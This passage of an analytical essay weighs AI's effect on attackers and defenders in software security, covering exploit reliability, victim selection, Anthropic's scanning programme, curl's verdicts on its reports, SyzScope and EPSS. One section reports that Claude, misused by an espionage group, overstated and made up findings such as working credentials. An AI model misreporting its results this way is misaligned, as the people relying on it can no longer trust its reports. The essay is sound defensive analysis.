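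The hospital in the invented example would be a harder target. Its viewer uses the faulty image library, but the attacker may not know which release it contains or which compiler built it. An overflow that reaches something useful in one build may not do so in another. Heelan allowed for part of this difficulty by assuming an unknown starting state of memory or forbidding fixed memory positions in some scenarios, so the exploits could not depend on the details of one copy.

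A hosted service's code runs only on the provider's machines, so the attacker has no copy to test and must experiment on the live service, where the provider can watch. A Russian-speaking criminal whom Anthropic's September report calls GTG-50020 did this with AI agents that looked for flaws in live web applications and exploited them in the same pass. Hardware is an intermediate case. An attacker can often extract the software from a device, as the espionage group did, but an industrial controller's behaviour also depends on the machinery connected to it, and few attackers have a power station to test on.

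Some exploits work only part of the time, perhaps because the memory layout changes at every start. One success proves that such an exploit can work, which is all that premise 3 covers, but it doesn't show how often. To be 95% confident that an exploit fails less than one time in 20, the attacker needs 59 successes in a row. For less than one time in 100, it takes 299. A computer can run that many trials overnight on a private copy, but running them on a live target is hardly possible.

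An attacker who needs to know that an exploit will work on a machine they have never seen has a small version of the defender's problem. No number of tests on copies can guarantee that the exploit will work, because the target may differ in a way nobody thought to test.

### When a failed attempt matters

Failures are cheap for an attacker unless, as Lohn warns, they alert the defender. How much this matters depends on how often it happens. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s, and each failure has a probability a of ending the operation, for example because the target notices and shuts the intruder out. If the attacker keeps trying until one or the other happens, the chance of eventual success is

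s / (s + a × (1 − s))

| Chance that a failure ends the operation | Each attempt works 20% of the time | Each attempt works 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 71% | 99% |
| 50% | 33% | 95% |
| 100% | 20% | 90% |

In the top row, an unreliable exploit is as good as a reliable one, except that it takes longer. In the bottom row, the attacker has a single chance, and the only way to improve it is to test beforehand. (The formula assumes that one failure does not make the next more likely. If the exploit is for the wrong version, it will fail every time.)

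An attacker who fails can also lose the exploit. If defenders notice an attack that uses a zero-day, they may find and fix the flaw. Attackers call this burning the zero-day. Golden Gate Institute's experts add that intelligence operations often have only a narrow window, and that failure can also expose sensitive sources.

Checking becomes harder once the attacker is inside a network. Heelan points out that an agent can search for an exploit offline and use it later, but cannot plan everything it will do in someone else's network in advance. One wrong action there may get it thrown out and end the search. Lohn gives the example of a gigabyte of software, which a defender can easily scan for flaws but an intruder can neither scan on the spot nor send elsewhere without risking detection. Attackers can search open-source code for flaws without this risk because they can do all of it on their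 own machines.

### Choosing whom to attack

Even a perfect exploit gains an attacker nothing if the victim has nothing worth taking. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), Herley treats the choice of victim as a classification problem. He argues that attackers also have false positives, the people they attack without gaining anything.

In his model, M people in a population of N are viable, meaning that an attack on them pays. The density of victims is d = M/N. Each attack on a viable person brings a net gain G, and each attack on anyone else loses the cost C. Attacking everyone therefore earns

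N × (d × G − (1 − d) × C)

which is more than zero only if

d > C / (G + C)

If 1% of people are viable, for example, a success has to bring more than 99 times the cost of a failure.

When victims are too rare for this, the attacker has to select. Herley supposes that the attacker gives each person a score based on whatever is visible, such as where they live or work, and attacks those above some threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more viable people but also more of the others. Profit is highest at the point where the next few people would cost as much as they bring in. If tp is the share of viable people attacked and fp the share of everyone else, that is where

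dtp/dfp = ((1 − d) / d) × (C / G)

The left side is how fast tp rises relative to fp as the attacker lowers the threshold. It is high at first, when the attacker is choosing only near-certain victims, and then falls steadily. When victims become rarer, the right side grows, so the attacker has to stop lowering the threshold sooner.

Herley works through a case in which a successful attack earns nine times what a failed one costs. The attacker's score is fairly good and ranks a random viable person above a random non-viable one 90% of the time.

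| | 1 in 10 people viable | 1 in 100 people viable |
|---|---|---|
| Share of viable people attacked | 81.8% | 34.0% |
| Share of other people attacked | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Total attacked per 100,000 | 24,600 | 1,630 |
| Victims per 100,000 | 8,180 | 340 |

A tenfold fall in density cuts the number of victims about 24-fold. A tenth as many people are viable, and the attacker also gives up on most of those, because reaching them would take too many wasted attacks. Herley's abstract mentions a thousandfold fall from the same tenfold change, but that figure is for much rarer victims, when the density drops from one in 100,000 to one in a million and a success brings 100 times the cost of a failure.

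Better scoring would help, but an attacker learns to recognise victims by finding some, and when victims are this rare there are hardly any to learn from. Wrong estimates are also expensive. In one of Herley's examples, an attacker overestimates the density of victims tenfold and the gain fivefold, and thinks the score is 99% accurate when it is 90% accurate, so the return is almost 7,000 times smaller than expected.

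Herley was writing about fraud, and part of his argument changes for software. Attackers can often recognise a vulnerable server from outside, whereas a gullible person looks much like anyone else. Lohn notes that wide scans for vulnerable machines are simple. The attacker's score is therefore much more accurate for technical weaknesses, but no better at predicting whether the owner will pay a ransom or whether the stolen data is worth anything.

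The cost of an attempt also varies far more. Herley mostly sets aside cases where C is close to zero, such as spam, because attacking everyone is then profitable as long as there are some victims. Trying a public exploit on every server on a list comes close to this. Each use of a zero-day, however, risks exposing the exploit. Suppose an attempt costs $1 in computing, the exploit is worth $100,000, and one failed attempt in 1,000 exposes it and makes it worthless. The expected cost of a failure is then about $101. If a success brings $10,000, attacking everyone is profitable only when more than 1% of targets are viable, compared with 0.01% for an exploit that is already public. When the share of viable targets falls between these figures, an attacker has to choose targets for the zero-day but not for the public exploit.

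AI mainly lowers the cost of each attack. Anthropic argues that when labour gets cheaper and payoffs stay the same, previously marginal targets become worth attacking. Herley's equation shows how large this effect could be, because it depends on C/G as well as on density. If victims become ten times rarer in the example above but failures also become ten times cheaper, the attacker again goes after about 80% of viable people, so the number of victims falls about tenfold instead of 24-fold. Much of the protection that Herley found in low densities therefore depends on attacks staying expensive. He argued that they often would, because turning stolen passwords into cash takes work on each victim. That work may be harder to automate than the break-in.

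The same condition can be applied to findings instead of people, although Herley does not do so. Let d be the share of an attacker's candidates that lead to a working exploit. If trying a candidate costs $30 and an exploit is worth $30,000, trying them all is profitable as long as d is above about 1 in 1,000. If trying one takes three weeks of an expert's time, the attacker will try only the most promising and ignore many that would have worked. Either choice may be profitable. An exploitable flaw that one attacker ignores as unprofitable remains a problem for the defender, because another attacker could still exploit it.

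### Valsorda's objection

Valsorda doubts that attackers have a much easier job than defenders. Like Anthropic, he thinks the difficulty has moved from finding flaws to checking them, but he says attackers "probably have the same triage bottleneck." Anyone who asks a model for bugs gets roughly the same mixture of real and imaginary ones.

In many cases, an attacker who has to build an exploit probably does more work on each finding than a defender does. But whether that work becomes a bottleneck also depends on how many findings each has to check.

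In the earlier example, 100 of the 1,000 candidates are real. Assume that 20 of those can be turned into exploits, and that the maintainer spends one hour on each candidate while the attacker spends five. The maintainer needs 1,000 hours for triage, before any repairs. The attacker, working in random order, reaches the first exploitable flaw after about 48 candidates on average, or roughly 240 hours. So the attacker needs about a quarter of the time, even though each candidate takes five times as long.

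This advantage disappears if the attacker wants more exploits. Five would take about 1,200 hours, and all 20 would take nearly 4,800. Valsorda's remark therefore fits exploit sellers and the larger state programmes, which want a stock of exploits for many products, but not a gang that needs one way into one popular program.

His other point, that everyone finds the same bugs, should favour defenders, as Garfinkel and Dafoe calculated. In the example, if the attacker and the maintainer start on the same day with the same list and one worker each, the maintainer has looked at only about 240 candidates by the time the attacker has an exploit. There is roughly a one-in-four chance that the attacker's flaw is among them.

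### False success reports in AI-run attacks

Attackers who use AI agents must check what the agents report. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude against about 30 organisations in September 2025 and got into a handful. Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, but it frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. For example, it claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, and presented publicly available information as critical discoveries. The attackers had to validate every claimed result, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

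The same report suggests that this obstacle was not very large. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a human then spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. Much of what Claude got wrong was also easy to test. For example, an attacker can check a credential by trying to log in with it, although the attempt may set off an alarm.

By 2026, attackers were routinely running such tests. In Anthropic's September report, which covers December 2025 to August 2026, criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group tested everything they found before using or selling it. GTG-50020 had its agents' findings retested for working access and included only the viable ones in its reports. The espionage group with the appliance lab told its agents to require evidence. A lone French-speaking hacktivist used some agents to vet findings from different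 AI models.

Anthropic does not report how often the models still claimed false successes, so it is hard to say whether they had become more honest or attackers had got better at catching them. Either way, the problem no longer seems to prevent fast attacks. One ShinyHunters affiliate collected more than 2,100 sets of access tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. The tracker *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 177 reported attacks involving AI in 2026 up to 17 November. AI carried out attack work itself in 79 of them, compared with 13 out of 80 in 2025. These figures count published reports, which may over-represent successful attacks.

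People still do some of the checking. Anthropic found that they remained heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing the results and making money from them. No quick test can replace the judgement these tasks require. An agent can confirm that a password works more easily than it can confirm that the documents behind it are worth stealing.

### Many targets or one

How much an attacker has to check depends mainly on how many different targets would be acceptable. An exploit that works 5% of the time still gets a mass attacker into 500 of 10,000 machines. Another week of testing might raise the success rate to 90%, but by then other gangs and new patches will have put many of those machines out of reach. This is why using untested React2Shell exploits could make sense. A mass attacker can also tolerate false successes. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials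 in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports on a criminal who used a team of AI agents to take thousands of credentials, enough that it would matter little if some were useless.

For an attacker with one target and one chance, the same exploit gives a 5% chance of success. This attacker can use only flaws in software that the target runs and exposes, so they cannot simply pick the easiest flaw. A minor flaw may be essential, and the plan may fail if a flaw turns out to be a duplicate that the target has just patched. The attacker has to learn the target's versions and settings without being noticed, then build a system that resembles the target's. The attacker may also face a deadline. Lohn gives the example of an attack timed to a crisis, in which defenders succeed if they delay the intruder until the crisis is over, even if the flaw is still open.

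GTG-50020 was in both positions. After tricking one AI vendor's test system into revealing its access keys, the attacker repeated the approach, with small changes, against about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. But its real aim was access to a specific Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The attacker tried more than a dozen ways, and according to Anthropic all of them failed.

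## What defenders must establish about each finding

Maintainers are less free than criminals to choose how much loss to accept. If they dismiss a real flaw, it stays in the product for someone else to find, and most of the harm falls on their users.

### Two ways to be wrong

Accepting a false finding wastes a maintainer's time and can make the software worse. In November 2026, Anthropic's scanner sent 45 vulnerability reports to curl, a widely used program and library for transferring data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, explains in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) that one report misidentified correct code as flawed and proposed a change that would have introduced the flaw it described.

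Announcing a real but harmless bug as a vulnerability also creates a lot of work, mostly for operators. Serious projects announce a vulnerability by giving it a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known flaws. Curl's library has about thirty billion installations, and Stenberg (2026) argues in *a CVE dispute* that every new entry sends security teams all over the world to patch, though the curl project never sees that work.

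The opposite mistake is to dismiss a real flaw, or to treat it as less serious than it is. In *SyzScope*, Zou, Li and colleagues (2021) describe CVE-2019-2215, a flaw in the Linux kernel, which is also the core of Android. Syzbot, a service that continuously fuzzes the kernel, reported the bug, and Linux developers fixed it within 52 days. But nobody had noticed how serious it was, so the fix took more than a year to reach Android's versions of the kernel. Google realised that the flaw could give an attacker full control of most Android phones only after attackers had started using it.

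Maintainers who accept a false finding often notice the mistake when they try to reproduce the crash or write the fix, but those who dismiss a real one find out only if someone reports the flaw again or exploits it. This makes it hard for maintainers to learn from experience that they are dismissing too many findings.

Suppose that examining a finding costs c, that a share p of findings are real, and that each real one left in the product does harm h on average. Discarding a finding unread saves c but costs p × h, so it makes sense only if

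p < c / h

The average harm allows for the fact that attackers never use most flaws. If examining a finding costs $500, and a flaw left in place has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of damage, then h is $10,000 and the threshold is 5%. A maintainer could reasonably bin reports of which 1% are real, but not reports of which 10% are. (The formula assumes that examining a finding always gives the right answer, which is generous.)

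The vulnerability reports that curl receives became much more accurate in 2026. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, the slides for an October talk, Stenberg (2026) describes an earlier period of AI-written reports about functions that did not exist and crashes that never happened. Curl stopped paying for vulnerability reports in February, partly because of these false reports, which had almost disappeared by spring. Some people who object to AI still tell Stenberg to ignore anything produced with its help. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) replies that this would leave users exposed, since the reports are now typically accurate. It would also mean ignoring nearly everyone, because all of the hundreds of reports that curl had received in recent months involved AI to some extent.

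Stenberg's slides quote the security firm Contrast Security on a scan of one large business application. The scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, which would take 1,780 hours to review at half an hour each.

### A bug or a vulnerability?

A bug is any mistake that makes a program behave wrongly. It is a vulnerability only if an outsider can exploit it, and that can depend on how people use the software, as with the image decoder.

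A proof of concept usually establishes that a bug exists. If it includes a working exploit, it also answers the harder question of whether an attacker can exploit the bug. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, quotes Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which maintains a widely used encryption library. He says a report with a real exploit attached is "basically job done", because an engineer can verify it right away. A file that only crashes the program doesn't establish whether the bug is exploitable.

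One of curl's disputes shows how long that question can take to answer. Before curl trusts a website, it checks that the site's certificate matches the name in the address. A certificate for \*.example.com covers shop.example.com, but it should not cover .example.com, which starts with a dot. Some builds of curl accepted it anyway. To exploit this, an attacker would need a victim whose program connects to such a name. The internet's normal naming system doesn't allow these names, so the victim's own machine or network would have to supply the address. The attacker would also have to run an impostor server there with a matching certificate.

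Curl fixed the bug on 8 December 2025, added tests for it and decided that it did not deserve a CVE. The person who reported it appealed to MITRE, which settles such disputes. According to Stenberg, MITRE asked curl for its reasons in February, May and June 2026, and agreed with the decision on 24 June, more than six months after the fix.

Curl's written policy is to fix all known bugs, whether or not they are vulnerabilities. Classifying a bug as a vulnerability determines whether curl publishes an advisory and whether operators know to install the fix quickly.

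Stenberg's October slides put most of the difficulty in assessing reports. He writes that AI reports are technically correct but often wrong about security, and that each takes hours to days to assess. Higher-quality reports take longer, while the fix is usually quick once curl has confirmed the problem. The longer assessment makes sense because a maintainer can dismiss a report about an invented function in minutes, but when a report is correct and includes a working test, the maintainer still has to determine whether anyone could exploit the bug. Assessment was already slow when curl received fewer reports. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes three or four reports a week, most of them quickly dismissed, and an assessment stage that could occupy several of the security team's seven members for days.

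### Anthropic's 37,966 candidates

Anthropic's open-source scanning programme is the largest public record of what happens to AI findings once someone checks them. Claude models produce the candidates. Six outside security firms then try to reproduce them, judge how serious they are and write reports on the real ones. Some findings skip this review and go straight to maintainers. Anthropic gave these counts for 2 November 2026:

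| Stage | Findings | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw, before any checking |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | |
| Judged valid | 6,009 | Real bugs, including known ones and ones the maintainer is unlikely to fix |
| Reported after review | 1,862 | |
| Reported directly | 3,225 | Findings without the same independent check, possibly including false positives |
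| Patched | 629 | Fixes released after the report, whether or not operators have installed them |

The two kinds of report add up to the 5,087 disclosures Anthropic announced. Anthropic's "true positive rate" of 94.2% is 6,009 divided by 6,376.

Only 1,862 of the 6,009 valid findings had gone to maintainers after review. Some of the other 4,147 were already known, but Anthropic says many confirmed bugs are waiting because it and its partners lack the capacity to report them. So even a defender with six hired firms has a backlog of confirmed bugs to report, as well as a backlog of findings to confirm.

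The queue of candidates awaiting confirmation is growing. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) put the totals at over 29,000 candidates and about 6,000 reviews. By 2 November, the candidate total had risen by up to 9,000 and the review total by only a few hundred. This is direct evidence for premise 4, at least on the defenders' side. Anthropic responded with OSS Scanner, the service that curl joined, which sends unreviewed reports to projects that ask for them. The service can send more reports because maintainers do the checking.

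### VulnCheck's critique

In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the researcher Patrick Garrity considers the same programme close to a failure. Of 37,966 findings, he counts 217 marked as fixed, 1,654 as duplicates and 419 as withdrawn. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings but recorded only 15 more fixes. Garrity also finds it odd that the true positive rate had risen from 90.8% to 94.2% while duplicates and withdrawals accumulated.

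Garrity's numbers come from Anthropic's public ledger, which listed 7,349 findings that the company had reported or planned to report. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives the rest of his breakdown as 4,866 reported and 193 not yet sent. Adding the 217 fixed findings to the 4,866 gives 5,083, within four of Anthropic's total for reports. The two sides therefore agree on how many reports went out but disagree almost entirely about how many led to a fix.

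Anthropic counts 629 fixes, nearly three times Garrity's 217. Its figure dates from 2 November, although it also appears in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), published on 30 November. The gap is most likely due to timing, since Anthropic keeps most details of a finding secret until its disclosure window closes, and the public entries therefore probably lag behind the fixes it knows about. Garrity's own tracking also suggests that 217 is too low, because he attributed 442 CVEs to Anthropic, although a CVE does not always mean that a fix exists.

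The fix rate depends more on the choice of denominator than on whether 217 or 629 findings were fixed. About 33,000 of the 37,966 candidates had not reached any maintainer, so nobody could have fixed them in response. Including them puts the rate under 2%, even with 629 fixes. Of the findings they received, maintainers had fixed 12% by Anthropic's count of 629 and 4% by Garrity's count of 217. Both rates are low, and Garrity is right that repair lags far behind discovery.

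His argument about the duplicates is weaker. He warned in September that other people would find and fix these flaws if Anthropic withheld them, and he treats the jump in duplicates as proof. But Anthropic labels a finding a duplicate when it turns out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. It marks as withdrawn the findings that someone else already knew about, those it has retracted, and some entries that it only edited and relisted. So neither 1,654 nor 419 is a count of false positives, or of flaws that somebody else found first.

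The definitions also explain how the true positive rate could rise. The rate is the share of reviewed findings that the firms judged to be real. A real bug counts even if it is a duplicate or falls outside what the project promises to protect. Garrity suspects that the rate is never updated after later corrections, which would fit the definition, since the rate is based on the firms' verdicts and not the maintainers'. Anthropic itself calls the number of patches a more reliable guide to impact, though a slow one.

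Poireault errs in Anthropic's favour by describing the 5,276 entries that are neither duplicates nor withdrawn as validated, unique vulnerabilities. Most are direct reports, which no outside firm had validated.

### What the unreviewed candidates may contain

The firms had not reviewed 31,590 of the candidates. There are several reasons not to assume that 94.2% of these were real, which would amount to nearly 30,000 bugs.

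The firms did not review a random sample, because Anthropic prioritizes findings that look high or critical in severity. Anthropic has published a comparison of Claude's and the firms' severity ratings for 1,868 findings in the ledger, of which Claude had rated 1,430 (77%) high or critical. The unreviewed candidates probably include a much larger share of minor findings, for which the rate could be quite different.

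Unreviewed reports probably also include more duplicates. Poireault reports that by October Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who wanted everything. Anthropic's November count of direct reports, with duplicates removed, was 3,225. Adding back the 1,654 duplicates gives 4,879, close to the October figure, which suggests that most of the duplicates were direct reports. If so, about a third of what maintainers received without review repeated something Anthropic had already reported to them or was reporting at the same time.

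For serious findings, though, the unreviewed rate may be as good. Pogorelec reports that professional testers checked 97 high and critical findings from an early version of OSS Scanner, covering 48 projects. They found that one was invalid and 11 were real but duplicates. The other 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure.

Other programmes filter much harder before sending reports. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. The share kept is far below 94%, but the rest were not necessarily false positives, because such a filter can also remove duplicates and trivial bugs.

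A maintainer who reads only the findings that the model rates as serious will probably miss some serious flaws. In Anthropic's comparison, the firms raised 38 of the 438 findings that Claude had rated medium or low, about 9%, to high or critical. The share among all minor findings is probably lower, because a finding that a firm has upgraded is more likely to reach the ledger. The same filter would still have kept 1,373 of the 1,411 findings that the firms considered serious. Maintainers can therefore use the model's ratings to decide what to read first, but discarding the lower-rated findings unread is risky.

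### Curl's 45 reports

The reports sent to curl came through the unreviewed route, and the maintainers have published their verdicts on them. The email of 5 November listed 45 vulnerabilities, of which Anthropic's analysis rated one medium and 44 low. It also listed 23 ordinary bugs, so the scanner had already tried to separate bugs from vulnerabilities.

When VulnCheck wrote about the case on 9 November, curl had published 34 of the reports. It had rejected 19 as vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low in severity and not yet decided on nine. Garrity took this as a reason to doubt Anthropic's true positive rate. Stenberg gave the verdict on all 45 on 18 November:

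| Curl's verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Just a bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Curl's maintainers confirmed fewer vulnerabilities among all 45 than VulnCheck had counted among the first 34. If VulnCheck's count was right, the maintainers changed their minds about at least one, which shows that some of these decisions are close.

The final figures support Anthropic's rate only if all bugs count, not just vulnerabilities. Curl found a real problem in 41 of the 45 reports, or 91%, close to the firms' 94.2%, but considered only 11% of the reports vulnerabilities. If the 31,590 unreviewed candidates divided in the same way, they would contain about 28,800 bugs, including about 3,500 vulnerabilities.

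Curl is too unusual for this to be a real estimate. It is among the most heavily examined programs in the world, so most of its serious flaws may already be gone. Its maintainers have also been raising the bar for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, and overworked maintainers have a reason to prefer the verdict that makes less work. But 80% of Anthropic's reports turned out to be bugs rather than vulnerabilities, compared with about 43% of the reports curl had received earlier in the year, and a slightly higher bar probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Stenberg considers the reports high quality but thinks they classify far too many bugs as vulnerabilities. Many describe problems that no user has ever run into.

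The reports still took time to handle. They were long, and although many included a proposed patch, the maintainers usually had to work out the fix themselves. Eleven of the bugs were still open on 18 November. Nine in ten reports are correct, but Stenberg says curl may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

Curl has changed its procedure to cope with the volume of reports. Stenberg (2026) says in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that the main maintainers feel overloaded and close to their limit. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone can help assess them, and has kept only the serious ones private. This rough sorting takes fairly little effort, because the team could quickly tell that over 90% of past submissions were below high severity, but someone still has to look at each one.

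The public list also gives curl some protection against wrong dismissals, though attackers can read it too. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Scrutinize our assessments* that every suspected vulnerability gets a label that invites comments. If the maintainers then decide that it is just a bug, anyone with a convincing argument can get them to look again.

### Low-risk crashes with serious effects

A maintainer who calls something "just a bug" is predicting that nobody will find a way to exploit it. Zou and colleagues tested many such predictions using crashes that syzbot had found in the Linux kernel. Syzbot was reporting more than two new bugs a day, while developers took 51 days on average to fix one, so they needed a way to decide which to fix first.

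The obvious guide to a bug's severity was the title of the report, which syzbot generates from the first error it detects. A fuzzer normally stops there because it is meant to find new bugs, and later errors are little help in finding the cause. But the first error may not be the worst. One bug that could let an attacker run their own code was reported as a read past the end of a block of memory, which sounds fairly harmless. The kernel went on to treat what it had read as an address, so an attacker who had filled the neighbouring memory with chosen values could make it write to an address of their choice and then take over execution. Developers took almost four months to fix this bug and never gave it a CVE.

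Zou and colleagues classed a bug as high-risk if it let an attacker write to memory, divert the kernel to chosen code or make it release memory it shouldn't, and classed all other bugs as low-risk. They started with 3,861 low-risk reports and removed those that came from immature detectors, concerned other versions of the kernel or had no working test. They also merged duplicates among the bugs developers had already fixed, because two reports with the same fix have the same cause. That left 1,170 bugs.

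Their tool, SyzScope, looked for worse effects in three steps. It first ran variations of the original test for up to three hours, letting the kernel continue after the first error where possible. It then analysed the code to trace where attacker-controlled memory could end up. Finally, it used symbolic execution, which treats the contents of that memory as unknowns and checks whether any values would make the program reach the dangerous point. They skipped the first step for unfixed bugs because almost half of the new effects it found came from a different bug, and they needed the official fix to tell which effects those were.

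SyzScope found high-risk effects in 183 of the 1,170 bugs, or 16%. In 173 of them an attacker could write to memory, and in 42 an attacker might divert the kernel to other code. A bug's first error was a useful but imperfect guide to its risk. Of the 287 bugs that began with a read from the wrong memory, 137 were high-risk, compared with 46 of the 883 that began with a warning or another kind of crash. A developer who ignored the second group would have missed a quarter of the high-risk bugs.

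A high-risk bug is not necessarily exploitable. Zou and colleagues did not try to defeat the kernel's other protections, and they wrote tests that took control of the kernel for only three of the bugs. SyzScope could also have missed dangerous bugs among the other 987 because of its time limits and focus on memory errors.

They also showed that ratings affect how fast a fix arrives. Developers fixed out-of-bounds writes, which write past the end of a memory block, in 29 days on average, but took 89 days to fix out-of-bounds reads. Fixes for warnings then took 83 days to reach one version of Ubuntu, a popular form of Linux, compared with 59 days for out-of-bounds writes. A wrong rating would matter even for a project like curl, which fixes its bugs whatever it calls them. The latest release would not contain the flaw, but operators who update only for security fixes would keep running the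 old one.

Zou and colleagues then tried to get the ratings corrected. They requested CVEs for 32 high-risk bugs that Linux had already fixed, and had received eight by the time they published. One of these CVEs led the Linux distributions Ubuntu, Fedora, Red Hat and Debian to act immediately. They also told kernel developers about six unfixed bugs. Two got patches, and the other four reports got no reply, probably because too few people were dealing with syzbot's bugs.

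## Which flaws a defender needs to fix

Leaving a dangerous bug unfixed often causes no harm, because attackers never use most flaws. They may ignore a flaw, never find it, or find it but fail to get past the next layer of defence. A defender who can tell which flaws fall into these groups has less to do than Premise 1 implies, since it assumes that every flaw must be closed.

### How many flaws attackers use

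Attackers exploited about 1% of the vulnerabilities published in 2025 (422 out of more than 40,000), according to VulnCheck data reported in CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized*. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) gives 1.4% for the first half of 2026.

The two percentages measure different things. The 2025 figure is the share of one year's flaws that attackers have used so far. The 2026 figure divides the 495 flaws for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in those six months by the number of flaws published in the same period, which works out at roughly 35,000. But 148 of the 495 (30%) had been public for more than a year, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), the longer version of Garrity's report. Attackers used only about 200 flaws within a month of publication, or 0.6% of the half-year's new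 ones. That share will rise as more evidence comes in.

Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploitation, does not divide the number of exploited flaws by the number published, because the published count can grow even if software gets no worse. More organisations can now issue CVE numbers.

Nobody can count an attack that nobody saw, so the exploited share also depends on who is watching. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* and two announcements from Empirical Security, the company behind a widely used prediction model, give the numbers for this comparison:

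| Who is counting | Flaws recorded as exploited | Share of about 318,000 published flaws |
|---|---|---|
| US government | 1,513 | 0.5% |
| VulnCheck | 4,599 | 1.4% |
| Empirical Security | over 18,000 | about 6% |

The first two counts are in *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026). The third is in Empirical Security's *Empirical Foundation*, which warns that even 18,000 is too low, because "no observed activity" only means that the company did not see any. (The counts date from slightly different months, and Empirical Security records exploitation activity, which may be a looser standard than a confirmed break-in.)

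A recent case shows that the number of flaws known to be exploited depends heavily on whether anyone looks for attacks. In November 2026, VulnCheck and others published more than 100 flaws in OpenEMR, a free medical-records system. VulnCheck put vulnerable copies of it online as decoys in seven countries. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that the decoys recorded 1,053 attacks by 27 November, using eight flaws, six of them new. None of the eight is on the US government's list. Six out of 100 would be 6%, so an average of 1.4% can hide products that attackers target much more than others.

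It is also unclear whether exploitation is rising as fast as discovery. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the year's CVE total passed 100,000 on 13 November, and that VulnCheck still puts the exploited share at about 1.4%. If that share applies to the whole total, about 1,400 flaws have been exploited, nearly three times the 495 from the first half of the year. Greig's *Google* (2026) reports that Google found 141 exploited flaws from January to August, up from 127 in all of 2025. But Rapid7 (2026), a security firm, counted about 40 newly exploited flaws in the second quarter, roughly the same as before, while the number of new high and critical flaws doubled to 8,539.

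Even if attackers use only a small share of flaws, the rest may still be dangerous. Attackers can build only so many exploits, and they presumably start with the flaws most useful to them. If defenders fix those, attackers may just move on to the next most useful ones. If AI lets attackers build more exploits, they can also use flaws that they now ignore. Garrity found that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery, or 1.3%, so AI-found flaws don't look especially attractive to attackers so far. But many of those flaws were only a few months old, and he warns that evidence of exploitation often arrives late.

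### Picking them out in advance

Suppose an operator's software has 1,000 known flaws, attackers will use 14 of them, and the operator has time to install 100 fixes. An operator who picks at random will fix 1.4 of the 14 on average. An operator who knows which 14 attackers will use can fix them all and still have time for 86 others. The fact that attackers use so few flaws therefore helps an operator very little if the operator can't predict which ones better than chance.

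The existence of exploit code is a poor guide to which flaws a defender needs to fix. VulnCheck (2026) found public exploit code or details for about 10,400 flaws, or 26% of those with 2025 identifiers. Even if all 422 exploited flaws were among them, attackers did not exploit the other 96%.

Many organisations decide which flaws to fix using CVSS, a standard score that rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. CVSS doesn't measure how likely attackers are to exploit the flaw. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates this daily, giving each published flaw a probability that attackers will exploit it in the next 30 days. The SANS Internet Storm Center, a security monitoring site, describes EPSS as a machine-learning model with about 1,400 inputs, including exploit databases and threat reports.

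Users of EPSS judge it by efficiency and coverage, which statisticians call precision and recall. Efficiency is the share of the flaws an operator chose to fix that attackers then exploited. Coverage is the share of the exploited flaws that the operator had chosen. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* compares the model's fourth version with a common rule based on severity:

| Rule | Share of all flaws to fix | Efficiency | Coverage |
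|---|---|---|---|
| Fix everything with a CVSS score of 7 or more | 50.7% | 6% | 74.6% |
| Fix the flaws that EPSS ranks highest | 6% | 47% | about 75% |

EPSS achieves the same coverage with less than an eighth of the work. The current version, released on 15 June 2026, is better. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports a ranking score of 0.633, up from 0.514, on a scale where guessing scores about 0.025 and a perfect model scores 1. The announcement doesn't give a new pair of efficiency and coverage figures, so 47% and 75% are probably slightly low for the model that operators now use.

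They may also be optimistic because they cover all published flaws, old and new, and attackers were presumably already using many of the old ones. In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) gave version 4 a harder test. They took each flaw 30 days after publication, left out any that the US government already listed as exploited, and selected the top 5%. They then checked which flaws were added to the list in the next 180 days.

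| Flaws published | Selected by each score | Later listed as exploited | Caught by EPSS | Caught by CVSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March to December 2025 | 1,919 of 38,368 | 40 | 16 | 5 |
| January to March 2026 | 758 of 15,141 | 11 | 3 | 4 |

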